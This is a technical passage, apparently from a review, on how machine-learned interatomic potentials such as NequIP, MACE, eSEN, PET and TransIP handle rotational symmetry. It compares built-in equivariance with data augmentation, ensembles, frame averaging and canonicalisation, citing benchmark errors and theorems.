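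To test whether the directional features mattered, NequIP was trained in versions that kept features up to order 0, 1, 2 or 3. The order-0 version uses only distances, much like SchNet. On liquid water, with 10 to 1,000 training structures, every version with directional features had lower force error than the order-0 version at every training size. Their learning curves were also steeper, contrary to the usual assumption that architecture doesn't affect the slope. Going beyond order 1 lowered the error further but didn't make the curve steeper. The pattern was the same when the versions were matched by number of weights or number of features.

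They ran the same comparison on small molecules, using 1,000 structures of each molecule for training and validation. The table shows the average force error in meV/Å for five of the ten molecules.

| Molecule | NequIP, order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | GemNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 42.2 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 8.2 | 9.5 |
| Ethanol | 11.9 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Benzene | 10.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
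| Toluene | 26.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Uracil | 26.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Every network in this table, including the order-0 version, obeys rotational symmetry exactly. The large drop in error from order 0 to order 1 therefore measures the value of directional information inside a constrained network, not the value of the constraint itself. GemNet, whose features are all invariant, had a lower error than order-1 NequIP on seven of the eight molecules for which both have results, so angles supplied as plain numbers can evidently provide much of the same benefit.

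Batzner and colleagues also reported that NequIP outperformed earlier models while training on up to a thousand times less data. That figure comes from a dataset of liquid water and three simulations of ice, where DeepMD, an earlier neural potential used as the benchmark, was trained on 133,500 structures and NequIP on 133. When training put most weight on the forces, NequIP's force errors were 9.5 to 11.7 meV/Å, against 25.4 to 43.3 for DeepMD, but its energy errors were worse, at 1.7 to 12.7 meV per molecule against 0.7 to 1.0. Putting more weight on energies lowered NequIP's energy errors to between 1.6 and 3.9, but its force errors then exceeded DeepMD's on three of the four systems.

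The saving thus applies to forces, and it comes from comparing two designs that differ in more than their tensor order. On another water dataset, the saving was smaller. An older type of network trained on 1,303 structures had a force error of about 120 meV/Å, and NequIP reached 123 meV/Å with 100. So few structures are enough partly because each one supplies many training labels. A structure of 83 atoms has 249 force components and one energy.

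### Several neighbours in one message

A NequIP message involves two atoms, the receiver and one neighbour. Stacking layers captures relations among more atoms, and the most accurate networks of this type needed four to six layers. MACE instead includes several neighbours in each message, without summing explicitly over pairs and triples.

The shortcut is to add first and multiply afterwards. If aⱼ is the contribution of neighbour j and A is the sum of all the contributions, then

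A × A = sum over j and k of aⱼaₖ,

which includes every pair of neighbours even though the network has added only one term per neighbour. Multiplying by A once more brings in every triple. Clebsch–Gordan coefficients then split the products into orders. With up to three factors of A, a message depends on four atoms at once.

Batatia and colleagues compared MACE with NequIP on 3BPA, a flexible drug-like molecule. They trained on 500 geometries from a simulation at 300 kelvin and tested on geometries at higher temperatures, where the molecule bends and stretches further. Networks with two-atom messages needed up to five layers before their errors stopped falling, while MACE needed two. The table gives force errors in meV/Å and the time to compute the forces on one structure. All the networks ran in the same software.

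| Network | 300 K | 1,200 K | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NequIP, order 3 | 11.3 | 86.4 | 103.5 |
| MACE, order-0 messages | 14.6 | 81.6 | 10.5 |
| MACE, order 1 | 10.3 | 67.8 | 17.5 |
| MACE, order 2 | 8.8 | 62.0 | 24.3 |

NequIP's original software gave a lower error at 1,200 kelvin, 76.2 meV/Å, but MACE with directional messages had a lower error still. Higher tensor orders reduced MACE's error at both temperatures, but the order-0 version was about as accurate as NequIP at 1,200 kelvin and ran ten times faster.

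MACE also changed the interpretation of NequIP's learning curves. Batatia and colleagues trained MACE on increasing numbers of aspirin structures. With only order-0 messages, the learning curve became steeper as the number of atoms per message rose from two to four. With four-atom messages, raising the tensor order from 0 to 2 lowered the error but hardly changed the slope. Raising the order also changed the slope only marginally with two-atom messages, which Batatia and colleagues think might reflect the limits of such a small network.

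The steeper curve may come from information about several atoms at once, which would fit both studies. In NequIP, going from order 0 to order 1 adds this information, because products of directions give the network access to angles. However, the two sets of curves come from different materials, and neither study tested this explanation across both. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh did find better scaling exponents at higher tensor orders within a single design, eSEN.

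### The price of angular detail

Each added order of features captures finer angular patterns but makes the products require more computation. Passaro and Zitnick (2023), in *Reducing SO(3) Convolutions to SO(2) for Efficient Equivariant GNNs*, calculate that the computation for the full product grows as the sixth power of the highest order L. Going from order 2 to order 4 therefore multiplies the computation by about 64, and most networks at the time stopped at order 1 or 2. The products also run inefficiently on graphics processors. Most Clebsch–Gordan coefficients are zero, so the processor fetches scattered numbers from memory and does little arithmetic on each one.

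Stopping at a finite order keeps the symmetry exact, because rotation never mixes different orders, but it discards detail. A metal atom in a crystal often has six neighbours at the corners of an octahedron, along the positive and negative x, y and z directions. If they are identical and equally distant, their harmonics cancel at orders 1, 2 and 3, and the first directional pattern appears at order 4. After one layer, a network limited to order 3 therefore has no information about which way the octahedron points. Later layers can recover some of this information from more distant atoms.

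Passaro and Zitnick found a way to compute the same products much faster, by turning each bond onto a fixed axis:

1. Rotate the neighbour's features so that the bond points along the y axis.
2. Evaluate the spherical harmonics in that direction. Only one of the 2l + 1 components at each order is not zero, so most of the products vanish.
3. Combine the features that remain, with learned weights.
4. Rotate the result back.

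With the bond fixed, the only remaining rotations are those about the bond. Suppose the rotated feature is a vector with component v along the bond and components (s, t) across it. A linear step may multiply v by one number, but it must transform s and t together into (ps − qt, qs + pt), so that rotating about the bond before the step gives the same result as rotating after it. The network can learn p and q directly, as functions of the bond length and the elements, and no longer needs the Clebsch–Gordan coefficients.

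The amount of computation now grows as the cube of L, so going from order 2 to order 4 multiplies it by about 8. A network using this method, eSCN, improved force prediction by 9% and 21% over the best previous results on two large catalyst datasets.

Lysogorskiy and colleagues describe another exact way to compute the products, which replaces the Clebsch–Gordan sum with a sum over points on a sphere. The number of operations still grows as the cube of L, but in benchmarks the running time grew only as the square of L at the values used in practice. They conclude that the computation needed for the products no longer justifies giving up exact rotational symmetry, although other reasons remain, such as easier training.

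### eSEN and smooth energies

*Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (Fu, Wood and colleagues, 2025) introduced eSEN, a network built on the bond-alignment method. Some earlier networks, including eSCN, applied their non-linear functions at a grid of points on a sphere. Unlike a product of harmonics, a general non-linear function creates angular patterns too fine for the grid to represent, so the result is only approximately equivariant. eSEN avoids the grid by applying non-linear functions only to order-0 features and using the results to rescale the higher-order ones.

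Most of the other changes make the energy vary smoothly as atoms move. Some networks save computation by keeping only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, so a tiny movement can swap one neighbour for another and make the predicted energy jump. eSEN keeps every neighbour within 6 Å and fades each message to zero as the distance approaches the cutoff.

Fu and colleagues tested these choices by changing one at a time and running simulations in which the total energy should stay constant. Limiting the number of neighbours raised the force error on crystals only from 44.0 to 44.1 meV/Å, but it made the energy drift. A version that predicted forces directly had a slightly lower force error, 43.6 meV/Å, and its energy drifted too. A model with low error on a fixed test set can therefore fail in simulations. Direct prediction was still useful as a first stage of training, since switching afterwards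 to forces computed from the energy gave a lower validation loss in 40% less time.

In a comparison on molecules, a version of eSEN with 3.2 million parameters ran about as fast as a MACE model with 4.7 million and had lower energy and force errors on all seven groups of test structures. On water, for example, its force error was 3.9 meV/Å, compared with 13.6 meV/Å for MACE. eSEN's messages involve only two atoms at a time, so high accuracy does not require many-atom messages like MACE's.

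### Constrained potentials in late 2026

The designs described here balance angular detail, atoms per message and depth quite differently. The settings below are for typical versions that Lysogorskiy and colleagues list.

| Design | Internal features | Atoms per message | Highest angular order | Layers and cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SchNet | Invariant | 2 | 0 | 6 layers, 5 Å |
| GemNet | Invariant | 4 | 6 (in its functions of angles) | 4 layers, 5 Å |
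| PaiNN | Numbers and vectors | 2 | 1 | 3 layers, 5 Å |
| NequIP | Up to order 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 layers, 6 Å |
| MACE | Spherical tensors | 4 | 3 | 2 layers, 6 Å |
| eSEN | Up to order 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 layers, 6 Å |

The best-known public comparison is Matbench Discovery, a leaderboard for models of inorganic crystals. Half of its combined score depends on identifying stable crystals, 40% on predicting how well crystals conduct heat, and 10% on predicting where their atoms settle. The results Fu and colleagues reported in 2025 for their best eSEN model correspond to a score of about 0.89 out of 1.

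On 15 November 2026 the leaderboard had 62 models with complete scores. The highest-scoring group included DPA-4.1, several versions of TACE, and EquiformerV3, all with seven or more layers. TACE and EquiformerV3 use features that rotate with the atoms. A three-layer version of DPA-4.1 with about 5 million parameters scored about 0.9, and models with up to 700 million parameters did only slightly better.

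Lysogorskiy and colleagues' own GRACE, a constrained network with three layers and features up to order 4, scored within 2% of the leader. So did PET, an unconstrained network with five layers. The ranking can't isolate the effect of symmetry, because the models also differ in size, depth and training data. It also covers only bulk inorganic crystals, not molecules, liquids or surfaces.

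## Teaching a symmetry with transformed copies of the data

A network without built-in rotational symmetry can learn it through data augmentation, which adds copies of the training structures in many orientations. This lets an unconstrained interatomic potential use fast, standard components such as transformers, but part of the training goes into learning the symmetry.

### Rotating the input and the label

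For a potential, each training step has four parts:

1. Take a structure with its reference energy and forces.
2. Draw a random rotation, with every orientation equally likely. To teach inversion too, reverse the sign of every coordinate in half of the cases.
3. Apply the transformation to the atomic positions and to the force labels, and leave the energy label alone.
4. Run the network on the transformed structure, compare its output with the transformed labels, and adjust the weights.

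A transformed copy needs no new quantum calculation, and each pass through the training set can use fresh rotations.

As with group averaging, the squared error of a prediction f for a structure x with label y, averaged over all rotations, splits into two parts:

mean over R of |R⁻¹f(Rx) − y|² = |s(x) − y|² + A(x)².

Here s(x) is the average prediction over the orbit and A(x) is the equivariance error. Augmented training therefore already penalises dependence on orientation. But in the earlier example of predictions for four poses of water, that dependence accounts for only 2% of the loss, so removing it would help much less than correcting the average prediction.

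A researcher can give the symmetry more weight in training by adding a penalty for disagreement. The network processes the same structure in two or more orientations, and the training loss includes γ times the squared differences between the outputs after rotating them back. With a full average over rotations, the loss becomes |s(x) − y|² + (1 + γ)A(x)². Ma used this kind of penalty for the two strands of DNA. The method adds computation because the network must run several times per example.

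Domina and colleagues tested a less compute-intensive version on PET, an unconstrained transformer potential. They refitted only the trained network's last, linear layer, using a loss that penalised equivariance error. The best weights for a linear layer have an exact formula, so this took a single pass through the training set. The equivariance error of most outputs improved only modestly, which suggests that ordinary augmentation had already removed most of the error that the last layer could remove. The exception was the stress, which measures how the energy changes when the whole crystal is strained. Refitting could halve its equivariance error while raising the total error by less than 1%. PET had begun to learn the right form for the stress only late in training.

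### How many copies each symmetry needs

Augmentation is practical only if a manageable number of copies covers the orbit. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many copies the symmetries of a potential require. They assumed that the energy changes substantially when atoms move by about 0.1 Å, so the copies should sample the possible positions at that spacing.

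The estimate for rotations is based on an atom 4 Å from the central one, about the furthest that matters within one layer. Rotating the structure can move this atom anywhere on a sphere with area 4π × 4² = 201 Å². Dividing the sphere into patches of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 Å² gives about 20,000 patches, with one rotated copy for each.

| Symmetry | Calculation | Copies per structure |
|---|---|---|
| Inversion | The structure and its inverted image | 2 |
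| Rotation | 4π × 4² / 0.1² | About 20,000 |
| Shift within a periodic cell 10 Å wide | (10 / 0.1)³ | 1,000,000 |
| Shift of an isolated molecule | No limit to the distance | Infinite |
| Relabelling 30 neighbours | 30! | About 3 × 10³² |

The rotation figure is probably too low as a literal count. It includes the positions one atom can occupy but omits rotations about the line from the centre to that atom, which move the other atoms. At 0.1 Å spacing there are about 2π × 4 / 0.1 = 250 such rotations, which would raise the count to 5 million.

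In practice, networks work with far fewer copies than either figure. Domina and colleagues trained PET for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the data, so each structure appeared in at most about 2,000 orientations. Bigi and colleagues point out that a large dataset contains many similar atomic environments in different orientations, from which the network also learns about rotation.

Transformed copies of the data do not help in the same way with translation and permutation. A network that learned translation symmetry from examples would work only within the range of coordinates in its training data, and no dataset could cover a noticeable fraction of the 30! orderings of 30 atoms. Message passing respects both symmetries, so almost all modern potentials build them in. A potential described as "unconstrained" therefore usually lacks only built-in rotation and inversion symmetry, and sometimes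 also does not enforce energy conservation.

No simple transformation of a structure teaches a network to conserve energy. A network that predicts forces directly conserves energy only if, for every pair of coordinates, moving the first changes the force along the second at the same rate as moving the second changes the force along the first. A structure of 30 atoms has 90 coordinates and so 4,005 such pairs. Checking them during training would take too much computation, so these networks have to learn approximate conservation from similar structures in the data.

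### Random copies converge slowly

Evenly spaced copies can teach a symmetry much more efficiently than random ones. Suppose the unwanted part of a model's output varies as cos θ when the input turns by an angle θ in the plane. Its average over four quarter turns is exactly zero, whatever the starting angle. Four evenly spaced angles also cancel cos 2θ and cos 3θ, but cos 4θ takes the same value at all four, so cancelling it requires more closely spaced angles. With 100 random angles, the average of cos θ is typically about 0.07 away from zero.

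Lysogorskiy and colleagues give the corresponding rule for potentials written as polynomials. A suitable grid of rotations makes the result exactly symmetric, but the number of rotations grows at least as the cube of the polynomial's degree, so doubling the degree requires at least eight times as many. With random rotations, the remaining error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of copies, so reducing it tenfold takes 100 times as many copies.

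An unconstrained model also has more to learn. Lysogorskiy and colleagues give the example of a product of four functions of tensor order 2, which has 5⁴ = 625 components. Only five independent combinations of these are unchanged by rotation, so a linear model without the symmetry has to fit 625 coefficients instead of five. The count is less informative for neural networks, and the unconstrained potential Orb-v3 has fewer parameters than several constrained ones. Leaving out the constraint may also make the weights easier to optimise.

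### How much orientation dependence remains

Domina and colleagues measured PET's equivariance error after training it on varied materials and molecules. Across test structures, the median ratio of this error to the total error was 10% for energy, 31% for directly predicted forces, and 26% for directly predicted stress.

The two parts of the error add as squares, so despite these ratios, most of PET's error would remain even if the model obeyed rotational symmetry exactly. If the force ratio were 31% for every structure, the equivariance error would account for about 10% of the squared error, and removing it would lower the typical force error by about 5%. A uniform 10% ratio for energy would give a reduction of about 0.5%.

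The network learned the symmetry in stages. Domina and colleagues split each output into parts that behave under rotation like a number, a vector or a higher-order feature. For about the first 20 epochs, even the force predictions behaved mostly like plain numbers, so they hardly turned when the atoms did. Then the vector part of the forces suddenly became dominant, and the parts of the energy that should be zero dropped almost to zero. The order-2 part of the stress appeared only at about epoch 200.

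The equivariance error of the stress predictions rose early in training, even though the network was improving. This happened because the predictions started close to zero, and a prediction of zero is perfectly equivariant. A small equivariance error is therefore informative only alongside the total error.

The same effect was stronger in a harder test, in which Domina and colleagues trained PET on a property of the electron density with tensor order 8, which varies much more finely with direction than a force does. PET's inputs describe each neighbour by a distance and a vector. Its equivariance error fell throughout training, but after 2,000 epochs it had learned only to predict zeros. Adding spherical harmonics up to order 2 to the inputs didn't help, but with harmonics up to order 4 or 8 the network learned the property. More rotated copies of the data would not obviously have helped,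 because the network lacked suitable features to build the answer from.

PET was also slow to learn a quantity that changes sign under reflection. The researchers calculated this quantity from the bond vectors of 1,000 distorted copies of one small molecule. The network's error did not improve for about 120 epochs, then fell steeply. Computing such a quantity requires combining at least three vectors, and PET's features initially contain almost no quantities of this type.

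Domina and colleagues examined a network that labels points along particle tracks in a liquid-argon neutrino detector. The network had been trained with random rotations, and rotating a recorded event left most of its labels unchanged. The labels that changed were mainly at branching points and in small structures that the network often misclassified anyway.

### Why the same models can fail a symmetry test

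A study from October 2026 seems to contradict these modest ratios. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, tested 64 pretrained potentials against exact physical laws, with no quantum calculations for comparison. For the rotation test they cut a cluster of 13 atoms from a crystal of each of ten elements, turned it by eight random rotations, and recorded how much the energy and forces deviated from the required behaviour. The score is

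score = exp(−(energy deviation / 1 meV + force deviation / 1 meV/Å)).

A perfectly symmetric model scores 1. The inversion test uses the same kind of formula for the stress in a small crystal, which must stay the same when the crystal is inverted. A deviation of 0.1% lowers the score in this test to 0.37. The table shows some of the results.

| Potential | Rotation score | Inversion score |
|---|---|---|
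| MACE-MPA-0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| NequIP-OAM-L | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| DPA-4-Pro | 0.994 | 0.035 |
| eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.919 | 0.148 |
| UMA-S-1p1 | 0.654 | 0.182 |
| PET-OAM-XL | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| Orb-v3 (forces from the energy) | 0.000 | 0.422 |

Most potentials with built-in rotational symmetry scored above 0.98 on rotation. Three unconstrained model families, PET, Orb and AllScAIP, scored close to zero.

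The two studies agree once the scale of the score is taken into account. The score compares orientation dependence with a fixed, very small standard, whereas Domina and colleagues compare it with the model's own error. Suppose an unconstrained potential has an energy error of 10 meV per atom and a force error of 20 meV/Å. If 10% of the energy error and 31% of the force error depend on orientation, a 13-atom cluster has an energy deviation of 13 meV and a force deviation of about 6 meV/Å. The score is then exp(−19), or about five in a billion. To score 0.5, the two deviations would have to total less than 0.7 on this scale.

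The test structures also differ. Domina and colleagues tested on structures from the same collection as the training data. The 64 potentials were tested on small clusters of a single element, which may be unlike the structures some of them were trained on, and learned symmetry can be less accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

Rounding explains little of the gap. Most of the models use 32-bit numbers, which adds to the measured deviations, but NequIP does too and scored 0.997. The score doesn't measure accuracy. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple textbook formula, scored 1.000 on both tests even though it describes real materials poorly.

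Inversion needs only two copies of each structure, yet many models did worse on the inversion test than on the rotation test. Bigi and colleagues explain that some models with built-in rotational symmetry omit inversion to save computation, because it is so easy to learn. Whether a model learns it depends on its training. Hänseroth and Dreßler found both near-perfect and very low inversion scores among models that don't enforce it.

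They recommend rotated copies as an easy remedy for low rotation scores. But PET already trains on random rotations, and the square-root rule suggests that passing this test by adding more would take a lot of computation. In the example above, raising the score to 0.9 would require cutting the deviations by a factor of about 180, which would take more than 30,000 times as many copies if the rule held for such networks. Averaging predictions over rotations after training is a more direct method.

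### Teaching the symmetry inside the network

Augmentation corrects only the network's final outputs. Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025) added a penalty on the network's internal features in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*. Their method, TransIP, uses a transformer in which every atom exchanges information with every other atom in the molecule. It subtracts the atoms' average position from their coordinates, so shifting the whole molecule has no effect.

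A penalty on internal features has to specify how they should change when the molecule rotates. The rule is known for forces, but a list of several hundred learned numbers comes with no such rule. TransIP therefore trains a second, small network T to predict the change. If h(x) stands for the features of molecule x, the penalty is

|h(Rx) − T(R, h(x))|²,

for a random rotation R at each step. It is small when the features of the rotated molecule can be predicted from the original features and the rotation alone. A network that gave every molecule the same features would satisfy it perfectly, so it is useful only together with the usual losses for energy and forces.

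Elhag and colleagues compared TransIP with the same transformer trained on rotated copies of the data. Both had 14 million parameters and made five passes through one, two or four million molecules from Open Molecules 2025, a large set of quantum calculations. With one million molecules, TransIP's force error was 255 meV/Å and the augmented network's was 600 meV/Å. Their energy errors were 58 and 120 meV per atom, respectively. Both networks improved with two and four million molecules, and their energy errors became similar, but TransIP's force errors stayed lower.

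The gap was much wider for larger networks. The table gives errors after five passes through the data.

| Parameters | Force error, augmentation (meV/Å) | Force error, TransIP (meV/Å) | Energy error, augmentation (meV per atom) | Energy error, TransIP (meV per atom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 180 | 147 | 23.5 | 22.3 |
| 85 million | 368 | 74 | 100.1 | 12.7 |
| 302 million | 485 | 58 | 120.1 | 10.5 |

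The augmented networks performed worse as they got larger, more likely because training failed or was unfinished than because of a limit of augmentation. Five passes over the data are few for a network that has to learn a symmetry from examples, and PET, which relies on augmentation, is competitive with constrained potentials after longer training. The comparison shows that the penalty speeds up learning when training is limited, but not that augmentation would still do worse with more training.

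Elhag and colleagues also trained TransIP for 80 passes with the distances between atoms, which don't change under rotation, as extra inputs. In a separate five-pass test on the smallest network, adding these distances alone cut the force error from 82 to 41 meV/Å, so part of the final accuracy comes from symmetric inputs rather than the penalty. The 302-million-parameter version reached a force error of 14.7 meV/Å and an energy error of 1.6 meV per atom. The small version of eSEN, a constrained network, had a lower force error (11.1) but a higher energy error (1.9), while a medium version had lower errors on both (6.8 and 1.3). TransIP processed about 25,000 atoms per second at its largest size, compared with 15,000 for the small eSEN.

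The researchers rotated 100 molecules and compared the network's features before and after. One fixed rotation of the feature space accounted for most of the change across all the molecules. The network had learned its own approximate rule for how its features turn, similar to the exact rule built into a constrained network. Lower penalty values went with lower energy and force errors, but both fell as the training set grew, so the correlation does not establish that better symmetry improved the predictions.

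### When training must end in a symmetric model

Augmentation makes the training loss symmetric, but minimising that loss does not guarantee a symmetric model. For linear models with ordinary losses such as squared error, at least one of the best solutions is symmetric, because the loss is bowl-shaped and averaging the best weights with their transformed versions cannot raise it. For networks with non-linear layers, *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) notes that earlier work had proved only local guarantees.

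Training on a symmetric loss can produce a network that breaks the symmetry. Suppose a network has one weight w, the symmetry turns w into −w, and the loss is 0.1 + (w² − 1)². The loss is symmetric because w and −w give the same value. The only symmetric network has w = 0, with a loss of 1.1, while w = 1 and w = −1 both have a loss of 0.1. Training that starts at exactly zero stays there, but training that starts at 0.01 ends at 1, and training that starts at −0.01 ends at −1.

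Averaging the outputs of the two trained networks, one with w = 1 and the other with w = −1, restores exact equivariance. Given a transformed input, each network produces the transformed output of the other, so transforming the input transforms the average in the same way. If researchers draw the starting weights from a distribution in which w and −w are equally likely, about half of the networks end at w = 1 and half at w = −1.

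*Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* (Gerken and Kessel, 2024) proves that training on transformed copies can make an ensemble of very wide networks respect a symmetry. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. In the limit of infinite width, the average prediction is a sum of the training labels, each multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the similarity between the new input and the training inputs. If the group of transformations is finite and training includes every transformed copy, transforming the new input only rearranges the coefficients among the copies of each training input. For an invariant target, those copies all have the same label, so the prediction doesn't change.

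The ensemble is equivariant throughout training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. This holds even before training starts, when its predictions are useless, so the theorem does not imply that the ensemble is accurate.

Gerken and Kessel tested the result on a simple model of magnetism, a 5 × 5 grid of spins whose energy stays the same when the grid is rotated by a quarter turn. On random inputs far outside the training range, individual networks deviated from invariance by 82% of a typical energy. The average of a large ensemble of wide networks deviated by about 0.8%.

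They also trained image classifiers on rotated pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. The table gives the average number of rotations, out of 16, for which a classifier predicted the same class as for the unrotated image.

| Method | Matching predictions out of 16 |
|---|---|
| One network with augmentation | 12.8 |
| Average of 100 networks with augmentation | 15.2 |
| Network with built-in rotations | 15.1 |
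| Canonicalisation | 12.4 |

The network with built-in rotations falls short of 16 because turning an image by 22.5 degrees requires interpolation between pixels. The ensemble matches it, but requires training and running 100 networks. The sampling error again follows the square-root rule, so halving it takes four times as many networks. For continuous groups, using copies at a finite set of angles adds another error, which shrinks as the angles get closer together.

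The 2024 ensemble study showed that an ensemble's average prediction can be equivariant without infinitely wide networks. Its theorem covers networks of any size trained on randomly transformed copies with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. It holds for any compact group, which includes rotations but not unlimited shifts. The starting weights must come from a symmetric distribution, which the usual random normal values provide, and the architecture must not favour one orientation. A convolutional filter whose non-zero weights form an L shape violates the second condition for quarter turns, because the turned filter no longer fits the permitted shape. If both conditions hold, each training step keeps the distribution of weights symmetric, so the average prediction is equivariant throughout training. The theorem applies to an infinite ensemble and gives no bound for a small one.

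*Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024) shows that, in the infinite-width limit, the average of ordinary networks trained with augmentation converges to the average of group convolutional networks. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and small training steps. In that limit, augmentation and built-in symmetry give the same average prediction, as with the kernel methods discussed earlier. Networks used in practice have finite width, learn their own features and are usually not averaged, so the result does not show which method gives them lower error.

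## Averaging over transformations and fixing a standard pose

Augmentation leaves a network whose predictions still depend slightly on orientation. Group averaging reduces that dependence without changing any weights.

### Averaging over a grid of rotations

When all poses are equally likely, averaging cannot raise the expected squared error, as shown earlier. It takes one run of the network for each member of the group, so 4 runs for quarter turns of the plane and 24 for the rotations of a cube. Averaging over all rotations would take infinitely many runs, so software uses a finite grid of rotations. Domina and colleagues combine a Lebedev grid, a standard set of weighted directions for a chosen axis, with evenly spaced turns about that axis. Averaging over this grid exactly cancels every angular pattern up to a certain fineness, as evenly spaced angles do in the plane.

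Langer, Pozdnyakov and Ceriotti (2024), in *Probing the effects of broken symmetries in machine learning*, tested grids of 18, 36, 75 and 150 rotations on a version of PET, the unconstrained potential discussed above. They trained it with random rotations on 1,593 structures of bulk water. The table gives the average difference between the model's raw predictions and its predictions averaged over 150 rotations.

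| Structures | Energy of the whole structure (meV) | Forces (meV/Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, 64 molecules each | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| Simulated liquid at 300 K, 512 molecules | 8.0 | 1.2 |
| One isolated molecule at 300 K | 2.7 | 12.0 |

On the test set, PET's force error against the quantum calculations was about 17 meV/Å, so orientation accounted for little of it. The dependence on orientation was greatest for the isolated molecule, which is unlike anything in the training data. Averaging over 36 rotations reduced the force difference at least tenfold in all three cases. In the earlier example of the strict rotation test, a tenfold reduction would raise the score from five in a billion to about 0.15.

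### A few poses computed from the input

*Frame averaging* makes the symmetry exact with far fewer runs of the model. Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, average over a small set of transformations F(x), called a frame, that depends on the input x. The frame must transform with the input, so that F(gx) = gF(x).

This condition is enough to make the average invariant. For the input x, the network runs on the poses h⁻¹x for each h in F(x). For gx, it runs on h⁻¹gx for each h in F(gx). Each of these h equals gk for some k in F(x), so h⁻¹gx = k⁻¹g⁻¹gx = k⁻¹x. The network therefore receives the same poses for gx as for x, and the average is the same.

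One way to build a frame is to align the points with their principal axes, the directions in which they are most and least spread out. For the stretched water molecule in the plane, this takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average position of the three atoms, (0.026, 0.411).
2. Add up x², y² and xy over the shifted atoms, which gives 1.270, 0.255 and 0.065.
3. Find the direction of greatest spread. Its angle to the x axis is ½ arctan(2 × 0.065 / (1.270 − 0.255)) = 3.6 degrees. The second axis is perpendicular to it.
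4. Write each atom's position as distances along these two axes.

An axis has no preferred sign, since the atoms' spread is the same along a direction and its opposite. Two axes with two possible signs each leave four poses.

| Signs of the axes | Oxygen | Stretched hydrogen | Other hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (−0.05, −0.41) | (0.82, 0.18) | (−0.77, 0.22) |
| −, − | (0.05, 0.41) | (−0.82, −0.18) | (0.77, −0.22) |
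| +, − | (−0.05, 0.41) | (0.82, −0.18) | (−0.77, −0.22) |
| −, + | (0.05, −0.41) | (−0.82, 0.18) | (0.77, 0.22) |

The first two poses differ by a half turn, and the last two are their mirror images. A model that should respect rotations but not reflections uses only the first two. In three dimensions, the three axes give eight poses, or four without reflections. Turning the molecule by any angle before the first step gives the same set of poses. For forces, the method rotates each prediction back before averaging.

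*FAENet* (Duval, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) reduced the computation further by picking one of the eight poses at random each time the network runs. This was up to eight times faster than using all eight, and the predictions were still almost perfectly invariant. It amounts to augmentation with eight orientations per structure instead of infinitely many. A catalyst dataset in which the metal surface always lies below the molecule needs only two poses, because only rotations about the vertical matter.

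### A single standard pose

Canonicalisation uses a single pose for each input. This is simple for translations, because subtracting the average position always works. For rotations, the principal axes leave several possible poses, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them or another way to pick an orientation.

Kaba, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariance with Learned Canonicalization Functions*, proposed training a small network to choose the pose and letting an ordinary network of any design make the prediction. In three dimensions, the small network can output two vectors that rotate with the molecule. The first vector gives one axis, the part of the second perpendicular to the first gives another, and the cross product of these two axes gives the third.

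This recipe is unstable when the two vectors are nearly parallel. If the first is (1, 0, 0) and the second is (1, 0.01, 0), the second axis points along +y. Changing the second vector to (1, −0.01, 0) makes that axis point along −y, which turns the standard pose by 180 degrees.

### Why a standard pose can jump

Principal axes have a similar problem. Suppose two carbon atoms lie at (±a, 0) and two oxygen atoms at (0, ±1), with distances in ångströms. The first axis runs through the carbon atoms if a is 1.01, because they are further apart, and through the oxygen atoms if a is 0.99. Moving each carbon atom by 0.02 Å therefore turns the standard pose by 90 degrees.

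If the unconstrained network predicts 4.5 kcal/mol for one orientation and 4.6 for the other, the energy jumps by 0.1 kcal/mol. The energy is still exactly invariant under rotation on each side of the jump. The forces are computed from the slope of the energy and don't include the jump, so the total energy of a simulation changes by 0.1 kcal/mol at each crossing. If the arrangement is slightly irregular, the axes rotate over a short distance instead of jumping, so the energy changes steeply and the forces are large and wrong.

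In *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024) proved that every rule for choosing a standard pose is discontinuous at some arrangement of labelled points, if there are at least two points in the plane or three in space. In the plane, averaging over any fixed number of equally weighted poses doesn't remove the discontinuities either.

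Two points, P and Q, around a fixed centre in the plane show why. Suppose a continuous rule existed. Let β be the direction of P in the standard pose and φ the angle from P to Q, so that Q lies in the direction β + φ. As Q moves once around the centre relative to P, φ increases by 360 degrees. If Q is very close to the centre, this hardly changes the arrangement, so the standard pose hardly changes and β makes no full turn. If P is very close to the centre instead, the standard pose depends almost entirely on Q, so Q's direction β + φ must stay almost fixed and β must make one full turn backwards. The distances of P and Q from the centre can change gradually from the first case to the second, but the number of full turns is a whole number and can't change gradually from 0 to −1. The rule must therefore jump somewhere in between.

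Identical atoms have no labels, and Dym and colleagues left open whether a continuous rule exists for unlabelled points.

### Weighted poses

The remedy is to give each pose a weight that falls to zero before the pose becomes ambiguous. For a set of points in the plane, Dym and colleagues use one pose per point, rotating the whole set so that the point lies along the x axis. A point's direction is undefined only at the centre, so points much closer to the centre than the furthest point get zero weight.

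For example, the weight could rise linearly from 0 at half the largest distance to 1 at the largest distance. With points at distances 2 and 1.5 from the centre, the weights are 1 and 0.5, or ⅔ and ⅓ after dividing by their sum. If the network predicts 4.4 in the first pose and 4.7 in the second, the result is 4.5. As the second point moves inwards, its weight falls to 0 and the result moves smoothly to the prediction from the first pose alone. The weights depend only on distances, so the result is also exactly invariant.

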